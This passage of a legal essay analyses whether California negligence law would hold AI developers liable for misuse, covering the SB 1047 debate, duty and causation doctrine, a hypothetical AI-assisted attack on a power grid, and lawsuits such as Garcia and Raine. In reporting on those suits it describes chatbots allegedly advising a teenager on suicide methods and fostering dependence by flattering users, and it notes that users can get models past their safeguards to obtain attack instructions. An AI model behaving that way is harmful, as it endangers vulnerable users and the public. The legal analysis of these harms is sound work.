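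The coalition was criticising the spring version's "limited duty exemption", which let a developer avoid most of the bill's duties by ruling out hazardous capabilities in advance. The coalition described this as a demand for a guarantee, and the legislature removed the exemption that summer. The amended bill still combined advance duties with later liability, though in a milder form. A developer had to prepare a protocol before training and remained liable in tort afterwards. This combination was new for software but not for American law in general, since many businesses carry both burdens, including the sandwich shops in the supporters' comparison.

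Engine (2024), an advocacy group for startups, objected on 6 August that the bill attached liability to a safety determination made before training, "rather than to problematic end uses or users". It called certifying a model's safety before anyone could test it "guesswork at best or disingenuous at worst". This criticism also fits the spring text better than the later versions, which required a plan for testing the model instead of a determination that it was safe. But a developer could still have broken the law by failing to write or follow that plan, even if nobody misused the model.

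At the July hearing, after Wiener told him that people could already sue over harm from an AI model, Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked, "why add something for the Attorney General?" Wiener answered that the bill "actually defines a responsibility" to do the testing. He said that the bill would leave tort law in place, and that testing would reduce the risk of anybody ever needing to use it.

This defence of SB 1047 is sensible, but accepting it means accepting much of what opponents said about the bill's novelty. Wiener describes the responsibility to test as separate from the tort duty and says it applies before a tort claim can exist. Patterson also thought the penalties might be heavy-handed. Wiener replied that the Attorney General has too few resources to sue often and would act only in the most extreme cases. That limits how much the Attorney General's new power would have burdened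 developers in practice, but it would still have been a new power.

### Dean Ball, who accepted the premise

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, opposed SB 1047 from the day its text appeared. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an early 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he accepted the supporters' main legal claim. He wrote that tort liability "always exists in the background" unless a law removes it, and that in all likelihood it already applies to AI.

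He reached that view after the debate on the bill had ended. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he admits that liability had confused him, along with many others, during that debate. But most of his 2024 objections to SB 1047 do not depend on developers having been exempt from tort law.

Ball gave his reasons in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, written in August 2024 just after the bill adopted the words "reasonable care". He argued that nobody could say what reasonable care required, because the bill relied on safety standards that did not exist. He also objected that developers had to take care over versions of their models that other people had fine-tuned. Finally, he pointed to a kind of critical harm that involved a model giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack, which he said nearly any model would do for a user who knew how to get around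 its safeguards. This last objection made the bill sound broader than it was, because such an attack also had to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

Ball had hoped that a developer's safety plan would largely decide whether it was liable, as he thought Anthropic's proposed amendments would provide. A developer whose plan was as good as its competitors' would then have known its legal position. In the August text, the plan was only one of several things for a court or jury to consider. Ball feared that the outcome would be "in essence, strict liability", especially for developers of open models. By 2025 he was describing SB 1047 as a tort liability bill that did not impose strict liability. The two statements are compatible, since in 2024 he was predicting how juries would apply the standard, though he offered no evidence for the prediction.

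Ball also thought supporters had not shown that the bill was needed. Broad liability waivers and the freedom to release software without permission had helped the industry grow, and he considered even a light attack on them radical. He wanted evidence of the danger first and did not think anybody had it in August 2024, though he said he would change his mind if it appeared.

The essays from 2025 help explain why a negligence bill would worry someone who believed that negligence law already applied. Ball describes software companies as protected by a "liability wall", made up partly of contracts and partly of lawyers' difficulty in defining careful software development. A plaintiff who cannot define it will have trouble proving breach. On this account, a statute that defined it even roughly would have weakened that protection without changing the underlying duty.

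Ball also doubted that obeying a regulator would protect a company from a jury. His example is a groundskeeper who blamed his cancer on the weedkiller Roundup. The Environmental Protection Agency rated the chemical as unlikely to cause cancer, but a San Francisco jury awarded the man $289 million, which appeals later reduced to $21 million. The compromises Ball finds acceptable therefore give developers legal protection in return for following rules. In one, developers accept a central regulator in exchange for immunity or firm limits on liability. In another, a company that meets its industry's best practices is largely safe from lawsuits, but it can use its own methods if it accepts the risk of being sued.

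SB 1047 gave developers new duties without any relief from existing liability in return. It preserved every existing claim, so a developer could have followed the bill completely and still lost a negligence suit. The supporters' premise makes this objection stronger. If developers already faced broad tort liability, as Wiener said, then relief from some of it would have been valuable.

Ball did not think tort law was enough to prevent catastrophes. He wrote that liability gives companies only a weak incentive to guard against the most extreme harms, because managers tend to disregard losses that large. He also liked parts of SB 1047. Days after the veto, he was one of the speakers on a podcast about the bill, *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). He said that publishing safety plans was a good idea in general, and that it would have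 helped to clarify reasonable care because a developer's plan could be compared with those of its peers. He had viewed the plans less favorably in August. He thought legislators, preferably in Congress, might usefully pass the audits and the whistleblower protections separately. He still complained that nobody knew what "materially enabled" meant.

### Which objections survive the supporters' premise

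If Wiener was right that developers already owed the public reasonable care, including care against misuse by strangers, the objections to the duty itself mostly fail. Y Combinator, the venture capital association and Lofgren objected to holding developers liable for other people's crimes, but tort law would already have done so when the developers were careless. The objection to the fixed requirements, such as the protocol and the annual audit, would remain. Sympathetic readers of the bill also saw some of its requirements as adding to developers' existing obligations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited a complaint by current and former OpenAI employees that AI companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks, and said that SB 1047 sought to strengthen those obligations.

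The objections about timing remain fully valid, because a negligence claim does not exist until somebody suffers harm. On the podcast, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described the bill as a kind of statutory negligence or product liability that the government could enforce without a specific harm. Ball, who had opposed the bill, agreed.

Andreessen Horowitz's objection to the remedies is also still valid. A developer's existing duty to compensate victims does not imply a duty to pay the state a penalty based on its computing costs, or to obey an order to withdraw a model.

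The bill's effect on litigation risk is less clear. According to Calvin, the August amendments listed factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz had warned in its letter that courts often treat even non-binding state guidelines as a sign of what is reasonable. If developers' duty of care was too poorly defined to enforce, such guidance might have made lawsuits against them easier to win. Ramakrishnan's argument for the bill depends on a similar effect, since he wanted developers to take their existing liability more seriously. The guidance could also have helped careful developers show a jury that their protocols were as good as their competitors'.

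## Whether California negligence law would have reached an AI catastrophe

In 2024 Wiener had almost no decisions about AI developers to cite. That May, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found little if any case law on companies that build general-purpose models, but they thought developers were already liable for physical harm they carelessly caused. Checking that view requires reasoning from cases about other defendants, including a radio station, a gun maker, a gas company and a drug manufacturer.

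Suppose a developer releases a powerful model without testing whether it can help with cyberattacks, although its main competitors run such tests. A criminal with modest skills uses the model to break into the control systems of a California utility, and several counties lose power for a week. Twelve people die, some when their home ventilators stop and others in collisions at dark intersections. Overloaded equipment starts fires that destroy $80 million of property. Businesses that suffer no physical damage lose $600 million of income. The police catch the criminal, who has no money, so the families, the property owners and the businesses sue the developer.

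### Creating a risk or failing to stop one

The plaintiffs do not need an earlier case about AI to establish a duty of care. Under section 1714, everyone owes reasonable care by default, and a defendant who wants an exception has to give the court a reason for it. The California Supreme Court confirmed this in August 2026 in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. Writing for five of the seven justices, Justice Groban (2026) described a baseline duty that binds "all persons and entities" unless a statute or a judicial decision makes an exception.

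But the default duty covers only people who create a risk or make somebody's position worse. Someone who did neither has no duty to protect others unless the law recognises a special relationship, such as an innkeeper's with a guest. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the sport's national governing body and the U.S. Olympic Committee. The Court of Appeal found that the governing body, which could discipline coaches, had a special relationship but the committee did not. The Supreme Court left that result in place.

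*Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) shows that a defendant can be liable for creating a risk even when someone else directly causes the harm. A Los Angeles rock station sent a disc jockey driving around the city, broadcast his whereabouts and promised cash to the first listener who reached him. Two teenagers racing after him in separate cars forced another driver onto the central divider, where his car overturned and killed him. The station argued it had no duty to control its listeners. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against it because the contest had created the danger and reckless driving by young listeners was easy to foresee.

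Releasing a model is more like running that contest than failing to supervise a coach. In *Gilead*, Groban repeated a test from the taekwondo case, under which a court asks whether the defendant's "entire conduct" created a risk. A driver who hits someone after failing to brake cannot escape liability by calling that an omission, since he was driving. The developer's lawyers would say that their client only failed to stop a criminal, but leaving out safeguards is likewise part of releasing the model. The comparison with *Weirum* is imperfect, because the teenagers there were careless rather than malicious and the station had urged them on.

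A developer would have a better argument if the criminal had stolen the model, though California's older theft cases reached different results. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a motorist who left her keys in the ignition owed no duty to a man the thief then hit. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, the same court found that builders did owe a duty after they left a bulldozer unlocked on a hilltop. Some young men who had been drinking started it, could not stop it and jumped off, and it rolled downhill into homes. The court required more care of the builders than of a car owner because bulldozers attract the curious and do enormous damage in untrained hands. A court would have to decide whether model weights are more like the car or the bulldozer.

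### The Rowland exceptions

A court that finds a default duty can still make an exception to it. The California Supreme Court set out the factors for doing so in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest cut his hand on a cracked tap handle that his host knew about but had not warned him of. The court abandoned old rules under which an occupier's duty varied with the visitor's status and applied the general duty instead. To decide whether an exception is justified, judges consider how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, and how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury. They also weigh moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance.

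Judges apply these factors to a category of cases, not to one defendant's behaviour. The court would ask whether developers who release powerful models should owe a duty of care to strangers whom criminals might use those models to injure. If so, a jury would decide whether this developer was careless. Groban added that judges assess foreseeability from what was known when the defendant acted, but consider the burdens a duty would impose in the future.

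Much of the evidence that could help plaintiffs prove foreseeability comes from the AI industry itself. The fullest early treatment of the question is RAND's primer *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024). It noted that people were openly debating the risks of misuse and that leading developers were taking precautions against them, which would help a victim show that the misuse was foreseeable. The novelty of the risks, many of which had never materialised, might help the developer.

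A developer that released an untested model in 2023 could have argued with some force that nobody could foresee an attack on the grid. By 2026 that argument would be much weaker. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a report that a hacker used Anthropic's Claude to steal sensitive Mexican data, and Anthropic's decision to delay a model's public release because the model was so good at hacking.

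The plaintiffs would also do fairly well on moral blame. Groban wrote that ordinary carelessness is not enough, but that courts have found blame where a defendant knew of a hidden danger, profited from a risk it had created, or had more control over the risk than the victims did. A developer that sells access to an untested model profits from the risk and controls it. But Groban warned that nearly every negligence suit against a business involves profit and unequal power, so these facts alone would not help the plaintiffs much. Insurance could favor either side, because insurers have no history of AI catastrophes to base prices on.

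The hardest factor for the plaintiffs is the burden of liability, as *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023) shows. Robert Kuciemba said that his employer had violated a local health order by moving workers from a building site with a COVID-19 outbreak to the San Francisco site where he worked. He caught the virus and his wife became seriously ill. The California Supreme Court accepted that an infected worker might foreseeably infect the people at home. It still refused to impose a duty to protect them, partly because nearly every employer in the state could have faced suits from an enormous number of people. Seven years earlier, in *Kesner v. Superior Court*, it had recognised a duty to the families of workers who carried asbestos fibres home on their clothes. The harm had reached the home in much the same way, but far fewer people could sue.

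New York's highest court has refused to impose a duty for the same reason after an actual blackout. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), a 77-year-old tenant fell on unlit stairs during New York City's 1977 blackout. Courts had already found the utility, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent. But the landlord, not the tenant, bought the electricity for the stairs. The court limited the utility's duty to its customers because liability to everyone injured in the blackout would have been too large.

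A California court need not follow *Strauss*, but its reasoning is awkward for anyone who relies on tort law to deal with catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledged that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" liability seems unfair or undesirable, so a developer's argument for an exception gets stronger as the death toll rises.

*Kuciemba* would still help an AI developer less than it appears to. The virus was everywhere, and an employer could not keep it out even by taking every precaution. Only a handful of companies build the most powerful models, each chooses when to release one, and precautions may cost little. Groban wrote in *Gilead*, following *Kesner*, that the most relevant burden is the cost of taking precautions rather than the cost of liability. That cost is small beside the harm if a developer can test a model and block dangerous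 requests. If a developer publishes its weights, the only effective precaution may be to keep them private, and a court would then have to consider everyone who would lose the use of the model.

### Makers of products that work as intended

*Merrill v. Navegar* (2001) is the California case whose facts most resemble deliberate misuse of a model. In 1993 a gunman killed eight people in a San Francisco office tower, using semi-automatic pistols made by Navegar. The pistols worked as designed. Survivors and victims' relatives sued Navegar for negligence in selling such a weapon to the general public, and they lost.

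The plaintiffs in *Merrill* lost because of a statute that applied only to guns and ammunition. Section 1714.4 of the Civil Code barred product liability suits based on the claim that a gun's dangers outweigh its benefits, and the California Supreme Court would not let the plaintiffs avoid that bar by calling their claim negligence. The legislature repealed the section the next year and amended section 1714 to say that gun makers are not exempt from ordinary care, though Congress gave them broad federal immunity in 2005. AI developers never had a statute like section 1714.4, so *Merrill* would not have protected them in the same way.

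*Gilead* may be more useful to them. Gilead Sciences sold an HIV drug called TDF. It stopped developing a successor, TAF, in 2004 after a two-week trial with 30 people, resumed in 2010 and began selling it in 2015. Patients who said TDF had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth alleged that Gilead already knew TAF was safer and had delayed it to protect TDF's sales. They did not claim that TDF was defective. A Court of Appeal allowed their negligence claim to proceed in January 2024, a few weeks before Wiener introduced SB 1047. The latest appellate ruling during the debate therefore favoured a wide duty.

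The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 3 August 2026, with only Justice Evans dissenting. Groban expressed "substantial doubt" that drug makers owe any duty in deciding which drugs to develop and sell, beyond selling drugs free of defects. He left that question open, but wrote that even if a wider duty existed, the *Rowland* factors required an exception for a company deciding whether to develop an alternative drug still in early trials. The law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* that the reasoning depends heavily on the new drug not having completed large trials or won approval.

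Developers could use the decision to argue that a model is a product and that the plaintiffs must therefore prove a defect. The first step is uncertain because, according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. If California's courts did call a model a product, the families in the grid case could probably still show a defect. Under one California test for defective design, a jury weighs the danger of a design against the cost and feasibility of a safer one. For a model without safeguards, that is close to asking whether the developer was careless. Having to prove a defect would matter more if a developer gave a well-designed but very dangerous model to a customer it had reason to distrust, because the model would not be defective.

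*Gilead* is also easy to distinguish on its facts. The patients complained about a drug Gilead had not yet put on sale. When Gilead stopped work on the drug, TAF, it still needed further trials, federal approval and a doctor's prescription, and any of these steps might have kept it from a given patient. Gilead estimated that finishing the work would cost $100 million. The plaintiffs in the grid case would complain about a model the developer did release and a test it could have run beforehand. But if they said the developer should have invented better safeguards sooner, their claim would start to look like the one the court rejected.

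The exchange between Groban and Evans is the most telling passage for the dispute over SB 1047. Evans argued that a duty would add little burden because manufacturers had in theory always owed it. Groban replied that she was confusing the general duty in section 1714 with an unprecedented theory of liability, and that neither she nor the patients could name a decision accepting that theory. Supporters of SB 1047 had argued much as Evans did. Developers plainly owed a general duty of care, but a court could have treated a duty to protect strangers from criminals as new law.

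Courts may also hesitate because, as Ramakrishnan points out, a model can help a criminal simply by being useful. In his examples, one model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to rob a cryptocurrency wallet, and another makes email so efficient that somebody can send far more malware. He considers it implausible that the developer should be liable in either case just for releasing the model. He also notes that courts often protect ordinary sales even from negligence claims, for instance by ruling that car dealers have no duty to check whether customers have a driving licence. The plaintiffs would need to show a danger more specific than general usefulness. In the grid case, they could point out that the model was not tested for whether it would help with cyberattacks.

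### Proving that the developer was careless

If the court recognised a duty, a jury would decide whether the developer had breached it. Breach would be easy to show in the hypothetical, because the developer skipped a test that its competitors ran. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey explain that when most companies in an industry take a precaution, courts typically treat a failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence. They list the precautions that leading developers take, including testing for dangerous capabilities, monitoring how customers use a hosted model, protecting the weights from theft, and releasing models in ways that make safeguards hard to remove.

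Negligence would be much harder to prove if the developer had done what other developers did and the attack had succeeded anyway. This was one of Weil's reasons for preferring strict liability. Ramakrishnan suggests easing the burden by letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's clear malfunction alone. California courts have not adopted this idea. It would also be hard to apply to deliberate misuse unless the developer had meant the model to refuse, because the model may have done what the user asked.

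### The criminal's part in the harm

The plaintiffs must next show that the developer's carelessness, not just its model, was a substantial factor in the harm. The claim normally fails if the criminal could have done the same damage without the model.

The plaintiffs also need to show that a reasonable precaution would have stopped him. That may be simple for a model that runs on the developer's servers, where the developer could have blocked the requests and closed the account. It is harder for an open model whose safeguards someone can remove for a few dollars. Better safeguards would not have helped there, so the plaintiffs would have to argue that no careful company would have published the weights. They might also struggle to find out what happened. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the victim of a theft may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system, and a downloaded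 model leaves no record with its developer.

Even if the plaintiffs prove all this, the developer can argue that the criminal's decision was a superseding cause, meaning that it broke the chain of causation. Under California's standard jury instruction, the developer would have to prove that it could not reasonably have foreseen that somebody would be likely to exploit the situation it had created to commit this type of crime. A crime therefore does not automatically break the chain, and an attack can hardly excuse the developer's lack of care if the danger of such an attack is the reason it should have been careful.

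Suppose the grocer from the earlier examples carelessly leaves rat poison on an open shelf, and a thief uses it to murder his uncle. Few grocers would expect this. But a poisoning might be foreseeable if the police had warned the grocer that somebody in the area was stealing poison and putting it in food. The developer is in much the same position as a grocer who had been warned, because researchers, governments and its own competitors have all warned about cyberattacks.

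Judges do not always extend liability this far. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey report that most American courts hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling a reasonably foreseeable crime, but some require the crime to have been especially foreseeable, and others refuse to impose liability even then. They expected states to disagree about AI as they have about guns. A large failure of the western power grid would also cross state lines, and a different state's law might govern the claims of victims in Arizona or Oregon.

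Even if the criminal's role did not defeat the claim, it could reduce what the developer owed. Since voters passed Proposition 51 in 1986, a careless defendant in California has had to pay only for its own share of the fault for losses such as grief and pain, though it can still owe all of the injured person's financial losses. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a jury put 75 percent of the fault for an attack outside a bar on the attacker and 20 percent on the bar, and the court reduced the bar's payment for pain and suffering accordingly. Suppose one of the twelve families loses $2 million of financial support and the jury values its loss of companionship at $4 million. If the jury assigned a quarter of the fault to the developer, it would owe the full $2 million for lost support and $1 million for lost companionship, and the family would have to seek the other $3 million from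 the criminal.

### Section 230 and free speech

Two federal defenses could defeat a suit that met every requirement of California law. The first, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post on it. Ball noted in Hyperdimensional that the section gives no general protection to software. The developer would have to argue that the attack code came from somebody else, such as the people who wrote the training data. This seems unlikely to work when the model wrote the code itself, and the two members of Congress who drafted the section have said they did not mean it to cover generative AI.

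The developer might also claim that the First Amendment protects a model's answers as speech. The radio station in *Weirum* made a similar argument, and the court replied that the First Amendment does not excuse a physical injury merely because words caused it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), however, a federal appeals court rejected a suit against a publisher by two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after relying on its encyclopedia. But in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), another federal court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. That publisher had conceded that it meant to help criminals. A model's general account of how a power grid works resembles the encyclopedia. Working code for an attack on a particular utility is more like a burglar's tool, so the First Amendment defense would probably be weaker.

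### How sure the scholars are

Legal scholars are confident that AI developers have a general duty of care, but much less confident about how it applies to misuse. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey wrote that the duty to take reasonable care applies to developers by default, even if no legislature passes a law about AI. Two years later Ramakrishnan called ordinary negligence the only kind of tort liability that "clearly applies" to them. However, the RAND primer reports considerable uncertainty about liability for harm by third parties. It also notes that unclear law can make some developers too cautious and lead others to ignore the risk, and suggests that policymakers may wish to clarify it. This supports the case Wiener's side made for clarifying the law, but not the claim that the answer was already known.

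Much of this scholarship comes from Ramakrishnan, who told Marcus that SB 1047 mostly clarified what was probably true already. Ramakrishnan co-wrote the RAND primer and the May 2024 article with van der Merwe and Anderljung, and wrote the 2026 article alone, so the agreement among these works is weak corroboration. Ball's view is stronger evidence for the general duty, because he opposed the bill and later accepted that the duty exists. No comparable opponent has conceded that developers have a duty to protect strangers from criminals.

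Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University also lead *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project that the American Law Institute announced in 2024. The Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes the Restatements, which set out the common law as courts have developed it. Courts often rely on them. For AI, the Institute chose instead to write Principles, which advise courts and legislatures on what the law should be. Geistfeld explained that there was not yet enough case law to restate. The project covers only bodily injury and property damage. Its page on the Institute's website lists talks and related articles by the two scholars but no draft.

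On this evidence, a California court would probably have let the families' case reach a jury if the developer had skipped a precaution that its competitors took and that would have stopped the attack. But judges might well have refused to recognise a duty, especially for open models and the very largest disasters. The outcome was too uncertain in 2024 for a developer to safely assume it would win or for a victim to count on compensation.

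### Losses that negligence law would cover

Andreessen Horowitz argued that tort law gave developers only limited liability, relying largely on contracts and on *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*. In that case, a homeowner said that his bank had carelessly handled his requests to change the terms of his loans and that he lost his house as a result. The California Supreme Court rejected his negligence claim because it arose out of the loan contract. The parties to a contract can decide in advance who will bear which losses, and the court did not want negligence law to change what they had agreed.

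Such a bargain does not bind strangers, as Lessig said of software licences. The general duty of care does not come from contract, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, and California has held that defendants can owe it to people who never bought their products. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that the maker of a brand-name drug owes a duty of care over its warning label even to patients who take another company's generic version, because federal law requires the generic maker to copy the label.

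The businesses that lost $600 million have no contract with the developer either, but they would still probably lose in court. The *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) arose from a well near Los Angeles that leaked natural gas for about four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses lost their customers. The businesses had no contract with the gas company about leaks, so the reasoning in *Sheen* did not apply to them. The Supreme Court still refused their claims, because it could see no sensible way to limit who could recover. A shop that loses customers orders less from its suppliers, who then cut their workers' hours, and the workers spend less at other shops.

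The firm was therefore right that developers would seldom have to pay for lost income, but its contracts were only part of the reason. The rule depends on whether the plaintiff also suffered an injury or damage to property. Ramakrishnan distinguishes "pure" economic loss from "consequential" loss, which follows from some other injury to the plaintiff's rights. If a fire during the blackout burns down a restaurant, the owner can claim for the building and for the profits lost while rebuilding it. The tailor next door, who closes only because his sewing machines have no power, cannot claim for his lost income. A butcher could claim for meat that spoiled, but probably not for sales lost because customers stayed at home when the streets were dark.

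The same rule could leave the victims of some serious AI crimes with no claim. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that defrauds people while pursuing its user's harmless goal, such as keeping an online business profitable. He thinks it obvious that a careless developer should have to pay, but finds no duty in existing law because the victims have lost only money. He proposes that courts recognise a new duty to take care not to release AI agents whose conduct would be a crime or intentional tort if a human did it. His need to propose this duty is good evidence that developers did not owe it in 2024.

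If a court recognised a duty and the jury found breach and causation, the losses in the grid case would probably divide as follows.

| Loss | Recoverable from the developer? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and bodily injuries | Yes, less the criminal's share of grief and pain | The general duty protects people from physical harm |
| $80 million of burnt property | Yes | The general duty protects property too |
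| Income that owners lose because of the fires | Yes | It follows from damage to their own property |
| $600 million of income that undamaged businesses lose | No | The gas leak cases |
| Distress of people whom the blackout did not injure | Mostly no | Courts make narrow exceptions, such as for a parent who sees a child die |
| The state's spending on police and firefighters | Usually no | Governments generally need a statute to recover it |

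Wiener had said that any harmed party could sue a developer under existing law. He was probably right about the dead, the injured and the owners of burnt buildings, though a court might have disagreed. Businesses whose property was undamaged, which suffered most of the financial loss in this example, could have sued but would almost certainly have lost.

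## How courts have treated negligence claims against AI developers

When Wiener wrote in July 2024 that anyone harmed by a model could sue its developer, he could not cite anyone who had sued and won. The lawsuits began in October 2024, soon after the veto, when a Florida mother sued a chatbot company over her son's death. Two years later, dozens of people had sued OpenAI, mostly in San Francisco.

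How much a case proves depends on how far it has progressed. A complaint contains only allegations. The defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge then assumes these allegations are true and decides whether the law would give a remedy. A plaintiff who survives that motion can gather evidence but has not won damages. A settlement ends the case without a finding of fault. A jury's verdict decides the facts between the parties, but other courts don't have to follow a legal rule until an appellate court adopts it.

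The main cases had reached these points by late 2026:

| Case | Who was harmed | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A user | Settlement, after a judge let most claims proceed |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* and 11 related suits | Mostly users | A judge combined the suits |
| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | A user | A judge refused to dismiss or pause the suit |
| Stalking victim v. OpenAI | A user's former girlfriend | A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the user's account locked for some weeks |
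| Florida State University shooting | A man whom a user shot | OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the suit |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, 37 suits | People whom a user shot or endangered | Complaints filed |
| KGM v. Meta and YouTube | A user of social media | A jury awarded $6 million |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he started using Character A.I., an app for chatting with AI characters, in April 2023. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he was addicted within a couple of months. He withdrew to his bedroom, quit his basketball team and spent much of his time in romantic and sexual conversations with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. His parents took his phone away in February 2024. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with one of the characters and killed himself.

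Garcia sued the app's developer, its two founders and Google, where the founders had worked before and after their time at the company. She argued that the defendants knew people would mistake a humanlike chatbot for a person and offered it to children anyway, without checking users' ages. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025).

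The defendants said they owed Sewell no duty. Conway rejected Garcia's argument that the company's control over its app created a special relationship with Sewell, like a hospital's with a patient in its custody. But she accepted Garcia's other argument, based on the duty Florida law imposes on anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others", if they can control the risk. Conway held that releasing the app to the public met this test on the facts Garcia alleged. Those facts included warnings from Google's own researchers that people might read too much into a chatbot's words, and Google's refusal, on safety grounds, to let the founders release an earlier chatbot.

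This is the reasoning of *Weirum*, the California radio contest case, where the duty came from creating a danger. The ruling is good evidence for Wiener's general claim, because Judge Conway found that existing negligence law applied to the release of a language model without relying on an AI statute. But she reached that conclusion in only a few sentences. She was also applying Florida law, so she had no reason to consider the *Rowland* factors that a California court would use to decide whether to make an exception.

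Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Conway let the company assert its users' rights, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But she was "not prepared" to call the chatbot's output speech at that stage of the case. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but she found that it had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) express anything.

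On product liability, the company argued that its app was a service. Florida's strict liability rule applies only to products, and courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products. Conway held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about design choices, such as the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, but not for her claims about the ideas the characters expressed. Lawyers have read this ruling differently. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defense side, describes the question as still open. Both accounts leave out part of the ruling, which depended on what each claim was about.

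Conway dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that the company knew about the danger and had supplied technology and computing that the app could not have run without. Conway did not decide whether the app had caused Sewell's death. According to Mondaq, the case settled before the court reached the merits.

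FIRE, a free speech organisation, calls the ruling's First Amendment analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and says that the Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. It also notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. Goldman, a law professor who follows internet cases closely, warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this might give plaintiffs false hope, but he also thought plaintiffs' lawyers might overrun the AI industry.

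### Raine and the San Francisco cases

The best-known California case began in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to their *First Amended Complaint*, he had started using ChatGPT in September 2024, mainly for help with schoolwork. His parents allege that ChatGPT advised him on suicide methods (Ayanian, 2026, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*). They also blame OpenAI because the chatbot did not disengage from the conversations.

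OpenAI's defense is mostly about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's November 2025 court filing, in which OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused the death. The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the platform, according to Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025).

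These arguments are reasonable to put to a jury but weaker as grounds for dismissing the case. Carelessness can be a substantial factor in a death even if the victim was already ill. The 100 referrals would help OpenAI only if the rest of the conversation did not counteract them.

OpenAI has also called ChatGPT a "software based service" in these cases, according to National Law Review. If a judge agrees, the families will probably lose their strict liability claims. Their negligence claims would not fail for that reason, because negligence law covers services as well as products. The ruling could even weaken a defense developers have under *Gilead*, that a product's maker has no duty beyond selling a product without defects, because a developer that insists it provides a service will find it awkward to claim a limit on manufacturers' duties.

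Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, and the plaintiffs' lawyers petitioned the courts to handle them together with the Raines' case. In the petition, they described eight people injured or killed through using ChatGPT. They accused OpenAI of designing the chatbot to foster dependence by flattering users, imitating human empathy and remembering intimate details, and of releasing it "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails". The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counts five deaths among the eight, of people aged 16 to 48, but cautions that the petition is a partisan document.

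Four of the eight suits also claim negligence per se, the rule that breaking a safety statute can establish negligence or raise a presumption of it. The plaintiffs rely on California's criminal laws against assisting suicide and, in one suit, manslaughter. Conway had allowed a similar claim in Florida under a statute on the sexual exploitation of children online. In each case the plaintiff had to rely on a law that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

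On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the petition to combine twelve suits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI had supported combining them, while the Raines and the bank acting for another victim's estate had opposed it. Murphy also stopped the parties from litigating challenges to the complaints until the court system assigned a judge to all twelve suits. A court would ordinarily first decide whether OpenAI owed its users a duty when ruling on such a challenge, so the order delayed that decision. No ruling on duty appears to have followed by December.

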